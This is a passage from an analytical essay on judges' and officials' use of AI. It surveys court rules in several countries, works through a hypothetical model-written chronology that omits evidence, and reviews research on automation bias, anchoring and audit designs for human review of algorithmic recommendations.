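India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for consultation in June 2026. The blog post *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) quotes provisions that would prohibit AI from adjudicating, sentencing or producing risk scores of any kind, including for bail or a witness's credibility. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the English criminal courts, also warned against tools that predict outcomes, but he recommended AI for drafting documents and summarising case files (Legal Cheek, *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*, 2026). Both treat a score as more dangerous than a summary. That is reasonable if the concern is bias against groups, but a summary can affect the findings of fact more than a score does.

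Most other courts also try to distinguish AI that supports judges from AI that replaces them. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that, under guidelines Quebec's courts adopted in 2026, generative AI can help with some tasks but can't replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation. In South Africa, the judiciary's policy is still a draft. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* quotes Judge Ingrid Opperman, who distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker.

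The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, has guidelines for generative AI in courts that guarantee effective access to a human judge. Taken alone, that guarantee might allow a machine to decide first and a judge to hear appeals. But the guidelines also give courts exclusive responsibility for exercising judicial power, which makes that reading harder to defend.

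In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge, in Cartagena, was deciding whether an autistic child's family had to pay charges for the child's treatment, and he included ChatGPT's answers to his legal questions in the judgment. The court held that he hadn't violated the right to due process, because he had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his decision. It also held that judges must be open about their use of AI, check its output and never let it replace their own reasoning.

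Under this ruling, it matters whether a judge consults the model before or after deciding. That is sensible but hard to enforce, because a judgment doesn't show which came first. To check, a court could have its software record when the judge saved her provisional decision and when she opened the tool.

### A judge who adopts a model's chronology

AI-generated chronologies seem to be permitted under these tests. The judiciary of England and Wales has tested AI for building them, and the European Commission's draft puts tools that do so outside the high-risk category. The Commission reasons that such a tool organises factual material without evaluating it or drawing conclusions from it.

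Suppose the invented claimant appeals and the file contains these documents:

- The front-desk diary has her name on 2 March, with no note of what she wanted.
- The office's log records that she missed an appointment on 3 March, and that an official rang her on 4 March and got no answer.
- A letter from the phone company, dated 1 March, warns that it will disconnect her on 5 March unless she pays.

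A model produces this chronology:

- 1 March: claimant's phone disconnected.
- 3 March: claimant misses appointment.
- 4 March: office telephones claimant, no contact.

The judge copies it into her decision. She then considers the law, decides how much to cut the benefit and writes her own reasons.

The model has made no recommendation, but it has settled two facts. It has treated the date of the phone company's warning as the date of disconnection, which helps the claimant, because her phone may still have been working on 4 March. It has also hurt her case by leaving out the diary, the best evidence that she spoke to the receptionist. If the judge doesn't open the documents, she will decide the case as if the claimant could not be reached and had told nobody where she was.

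The order of a chronology may matter even when every entry is correct. In Pennington and Hastie's experiment with students, putting one side's evidence in story order strongly affected the verdicts. A judge would probably be harder to sway, but a chronology also puts evidence in story order, and the person who selects the entries determines which side's story is easy to follow.

The legal tests lead to different results for this judge. The English position statement prohibits AI from displacing the assessment of evidence, and the model displaced it on both points, although the judiciary has tested the same kind of tool as a lower-risk use. Kerala's rule against using AI to arrive at findings would presumably cover the date of disconnection. The SCHUFA ruling concerns automated decisions about people and wouldn't directly apply, but its reasoning fits well, because if the judge draws strongly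 on the chronology, the important step has happened before she begins.

Two parts of the Commission's draft are difficult to reconcile. The draft classifies a tool as likely to be high-risk if it resolves an ambiguity in the sources it retrieves. A chronology tool does this when it chooses between 1 March and 5 March as the date of an event, so it can do high-risk work without anyone intending it to. But the classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which a developer can truthfully describe as organising documents.

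A rule against judges using chronologies they didn't write would be too strict, since lawyers and judicial assistants have always prepared them. One of the twelve judges in the study that Smith describes accepts chronologies from an assistant but says, "I will go to the individual documents when I'm writing the judgment". The same standard seems right for chronologies written by a model. A judge who adopts an undisputed list of dates is getting assistance, but if she adopts an entry on a disputed point without looking at the evidence, the model has decided that point, even though she signs the judgment and takes responsibility for it.

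Checking each entry against its source won't reveal what the AI left out. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst quoted by ITWeb, wants judges to look for these omissions and for any assumptions the AI made. A judge would have to read the file to do this thoroughly, so she would save less time.

Each entry in the tool could describe a document instead of an event, for example "letter of 1 March warns of disconnection on 5 March", and link to the page. The tool could also list every document it left out and show conflicting dates side by side. These changes would bring it closer to the organising tool the Commission describes.

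The court could also send the chronology to both parties before the hearing. A lawyer's chronology may be slanted, but the other side can object to it, which neither side can do if only the judge sees the chronology. The claimant would probably notice at once that the diary was missing.

England may soon apply a stricter test to witnesses' use of AI than to judges'. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has recommended requiring witnesses in civil cases to declare that AI neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. By contrast, under the position statement, a judge can use a model's chronology of a witness's evidence but has to review, verify and approve it.

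## Whether human review works in practice

Requiring judges to check an AI-written chronology helps the hypothetical claimant only if her judge opens the front-desk diary. Premise 6, that a human in the loop supplies what automated systems lack, therefore depends on what reviewers actually do, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Four ways that review fails

Human reviewers fail in several ways that produce different errors, though critics tend to call all of them "rubber-stamping". Suppose a system recommends cutting a claimant's benefit by 60%, when a careful official working without the system would cut it by 10%.

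- Rubber-stamping means approving the output without examining the case. Every error that the system makes then reaches a claimant.
- Automation bias means examining the case but trusting the output too much. The official may accept the 60% although he has read the diary entry that supports her, which psychologists call an error of commission. Or he may fail to ask about her phone because the system raised no alert, which they call an error of omission.
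- Anchoring means starting from the suggested figure and staying too close to it. The official thinks 60% is too harsh and settles on 40%. He has overridden the system, but she still loses four times as much as she should.
- Selective acceptance means following the output when it fits what the official already believes about people like her, and questioning it otherwise. The errors then fall mainly on one group.

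Anchoring affects legal professionals even when the number they see is plainly meaningless. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German lawyers to sentence a shoplifter after rolling dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Lawyers who rolled three chose about five months on average, and those who rolled nine chose about eight. Telling a judge that a score is unreliable may not be enough to stop it from influencing her decision.

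### Why a capable reviewer misses errors

The judge who copied the model's chronology could have understood the diary entry, but she never saw it. A system's output can also change how much weight a reviewer gives to what she does see. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give more weight to risk than to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

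Reviewers also run out of time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where the person sued rarely responds and court staff are often the only people who check the claim. Staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. For each one, they have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. The researchers examined 92 requests that the court had granted and found that six had defects that should have stopped the case, such as a claim made after the time limit.

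No AI took part in those decisions, so automation bias can't explain them. Having only four minutes seems enough to explain them, and an official with four minutes to check an AI's recommendation would have the same difficulty unless the tool made checking faster.

Agreeing with a system is also usually less work than disagreeing. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, expect that managers will be suspicious of departures from an algorithm and demand extensive justification for them. Suppose an official needs two minutes to approve a recommendation and 20 minutes to depart from one, because he has to write a memo. In a seven-hour day he can approve 210 files. If he departs from the recommendation in 15 files, he has time to approve only 60 more, so he finishes 75. An office that rewards officials for finishing files will therefore discourage overrides even if it allows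 them.

### Officials in Poland, the United States and the Netherlands

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined what help a person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation. According to accounts of the system, clerks rarely changed results because they lacked time, feared what their supervisors would think, and believed the computer was objective.

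There is no list of correct profiles, so we can't prove that the clerks were wrong to accept 99 results in 100. But 24 questions would have to capture people's circumstances remarkably well for so few results to need changing. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 for a different reason: the government had specified the data it collected in a regulation instead of a statute. The government abandoned the profiling the next year.

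American immigration authorities use a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people while their cases are pending. Reuters reported in *Trump's catch-and-detain policy snares many who have long called U.S. home* (2018) that officials had changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release. Officers could still override its recommendation. In a 2020 lawsuit, the New York Civil Liberties Union said that the New York office had released about 47% of the people it rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only about 3% after that.

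This may be extreme deference to the tool, or the officers may have been following their superiors, since the new administration also wanted them to detain more people. The numbers fit both explanations, but they do show that human review offers little protection when the people who set the tool's options also give the reviewers their orders.

Experiments can isolate deference better. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants judged teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the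 prediction again made no significant difference.

The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective acceptance. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the evidence for selective acceptance still comes mainly from one study of ordinary participants and from findings on how American judges treat risk scores for Black and white defendants.

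These experiments also test for automation bias narrowly, by checking whether officials defer more to algorithms than to human experts. An official who defers equally to both could pass this test and still approve a bad recommendation. This kind of deference long predates AI tools. Dyevre cites a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

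### Judges with a language model

Dyevre thinks the fear of automation bias in courts is exaggerated, because judges often override risk scores and Virginia's judges came to rely on them less over time. This is a fair reading of the research on scores, but that research is less informative about AI-drafted decisions, which a judge can sign without writing any reasons of her own.

The largest test of a language model in courts comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

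| | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT, with training on how to use and check it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT, with a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | comparison group | comparison group |

Training made a large difference to how much judges used the tool. Judges with specific training also made more requests to improve or summarise text and fewer open-ended legal queries, which they had been warned in the course were likely to produce invented answers. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what she wanted and asked the model to write or format it. In another fifth, judges asked the model to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from them.

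Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges don't appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That may be true of most prompts, but a fifth of them make a kind of request that the English position statement seems to rule out, and that is a large share. The logs also can't show whether a judge critically examined the answer or pasted it into her judgment.

In their main result, Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% above the average, in a district where about 20% of judges had received early access and specific training.

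This finding is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The court records stop at the end of 2024, before the two smaller groups took their courses in 2025, so the estimate compares districts that had more early-trained judges with districts that had fewer, rather than comparing the three groups. The researchers found that these districts were similar beforehand, but judges had volunteered for the programme, and a district with many volunteers may also have been changing in other ways.

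The effect is also surprisingly large. If the trained fifth of judges produced the whole gain, and judges have similar caseloads, each trained judge must have resolved about 32% more cases. Yet these judges submitted a little over 200 prompts each over 40 weeks, or roughly one for every five cases, since the average judge in the study decided about 115 cases a month. Trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, but such light use seems unlikely to explain the whole gain.

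The measures of quality are somewhat reassuring. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% for a typical difference in exposure. The researchers had GPT compare each judge's judgments from before and after the course. GPT rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with specific training and 42% for the comparison group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample without knowing which judgment was which. They agreed with GPT 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

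But neither measure would reveal an invented fact in a well-written judgment unless somebody appealed. The appeals in these records also stayed within the trial courts, and decisions by higher courts may take years. Premise 6 depends more on whether judges catch JudgeGPT's mistakes than on speed, but Mehmood and colleagues report no test of whether they did.

### Catching an assistant's mistakes

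The Los Angeles researchers tested this with law students instead of judges. They built an assistant that marks each legal requirement in a debt case as satisfied or not and quotes the lines in the file it relied on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 students each reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues randomly gave some of them the assistant.

Students with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often on the average requirement, and they took 26% less time. The percentages in the study imply roughly these numbers of defective cases rejected:

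| Defect | Cases with it | Rejected by students alone | Rejected with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have stopped the case | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Amount claimed was too high | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| The company could correct it | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Unaided students often rejected valid claims, and much of the gain in accuracy came from reducing these false alarms. This reduction helps the court and the debt buyers. The second row matters more for a person who owes less than the company says, although it covers few cases.

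The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some mistakes that unaided students had avoided, so automation bias occurred, but the correct recommendations helped more than the wrong ones hurt. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant would have done alone on six of the seven requirements, and slightly worse on the seventh. The researchers hadn't shown that these differences were more than chance.

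This is the best evidence here that a reviewer can add something to a language model's output. It concerns questions whose answers are in the file, such as the date of the last payment, so a reviewer who doubts the assistant can click on the quotation to check. A reviewer can't check in this way whether someone's three absences should be excused because their father was dying.

### The case against relying on reviewers

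Green would regard even a good result like this as a reason for caution. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for oversight that is "meaningful". He argues that none of the three has good evidence behind it, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

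His second argument is that when everyone assumes review works, an agency can adopt a bad system, tell the public that a person checks it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time.

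The robot court experiments support this part of the argument, since even a cursory human review made an algorithm's decisions seem fairer. An agency that mainly wants the public to accept its decisions therefore has less reason to pay for careful review.

Green concludes that if an agency trusts a system so little that it wants staff to override it regularly, it should improve the system or stop using it. He also thinks the agency should add anything important that the system ignores. This seems right for a tool that is wrong 96% of the time. It is less convincing for the Los Angeles assistant, which made some mistakes but helped students make fewer. It also doesn't answer premise 2, because an agency can't add a circumstance that nobody foresaw. Green himself mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

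Solove and Matsumi think human review has problems beyond inattentive reviewers. Machines work best with facts that are easy to count, and an official given a number will tend to focus on what it measures. A judge with a recidivism score may ask whether it is accurate and forget to ask how much the risk of reoffending should matter to the sentence. They cite an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had required in *Loomis* had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

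They also take up Green's argument that algorithms offer consistency while people offer flexibility. Officials give up consistency if they override the algorithm often and flexibility if they rarely do, so it isn't clear what a good combination would look like.

Overrides make decisions inconsistent when officials depart from a recommendation because of temperament. But an official who lifts the claimant's penalty after reading the diary isn't being inconsistent, because the claimant's case differs from those of claimants who never came to the desk, and the system lacked that information. The better objection to combining people and machines is that overrides based on temperament are common in practice and overrides based on information the system lacked are rare. An office can test this by counting both kinds. Solove and Matsumi's complaint that nobody has a workable blueprint for combining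 human and machine decisions was fair in 2024. The Los Angeles design now looks like a workable blueprint for checking documents, though not for the moral judgements that worry them most.

Green's own proposal leaves room for better-designed human review. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that research supports the kind of review they plan. Under his proposal, the public could then approve or reject the plan. An agency that took this seriously would have to run tests like the one in Los Angeles with its own staff.

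### What might make review work

One design makes the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These groups accepted bad advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best.

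Choosing ingredients is very different from sentencing, but deciding before seeing the AI's advice would probably help in sentencing for the same reason: someone who has already formed a view has something to compare the advice with. The office would have to give the reviewer the original file, because if she works from an AI-written summary, her first decision will depend on what the model included. An office that can't do this for every case could do it for a random sample and see how often reviewers' decisions before and after the advice differ.

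Another remedy is to require reviewers to give written reasons when they agree with the AI's recommendation, as well as when they depart from it. Agreeing would then no longer be quicker, and reviewers would be answerable for approvals too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight made fewer errors of omission and commission when they expected to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Accountability for other things, such as speed, didn't have the same benefit.

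Officials can get around such a rule by pasting in "I have considered the file and agree", and a language model can now write them a longer version. Requiring them to name one piece of evidence not mentioned in the recommendation might be more useful, because an official handling the claimant's case would then at least look for the diary.

Access to the original account seems to help if the design makes it easy to consult. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the original text cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This fits a broader pattern in the research they and Green cite, where explaining why the system reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, whereas quoting the file gives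 them something to check. But like the chronology, quotations don't reveal what the assistant left out.

Regulators favour audits of override rates, and some suggest that a decision counts as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The override rate alone is a poor measure of review, because reviewers could raise it by overriding good recommendations and because it can hide selective acceptance. If officials follow 95% of harsh recommendations for one ethnic group and 65% for another of the same size, the office will report a reassuring overall acceptance rate of 80%.

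A better audit would plant errors. Suppose an office adds 50 recommendations it knows are wrong to the 5,000 an official reviews each year, and stops them from taking effect. An official who overrides only 2% of recommendations but catches 45 of the 50 errors is a much better reviewer than one who overrides 10% and catches 10, although the second looks more independent. The office could also vary the names and backgrounds in the planted files to test whether officials catch errors equally well for everyone. Errors would still be hard to plant in discretionary decisions, where people disagree about the right answer.

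Human review works only if reviewers have time to do it. In Los Angeles, unaided students with ten minutes and a checklist rejected 8 of 11 claims that should have failed, while the court had rejected none of the six such claims in its sample. This wasn't a controlled comparison. The students knew that researchers were watching, and they wrongly rejected about 18% of claims that had no defect this serious. But the students were beginners, while the court's staff often had months of experience.

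Tools that save time could make this better or worse. If an assistant cuts the work by a quarter and managers respond by cutting the four minutes per case to three, the reviewer gains nothing. Raising the four minutes to ten for 30,000 cases would take another 3,000 hours a year, or the work of about two full-time lawyers. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may be issuing more than a thousand erroneous judgments a year in these cases.
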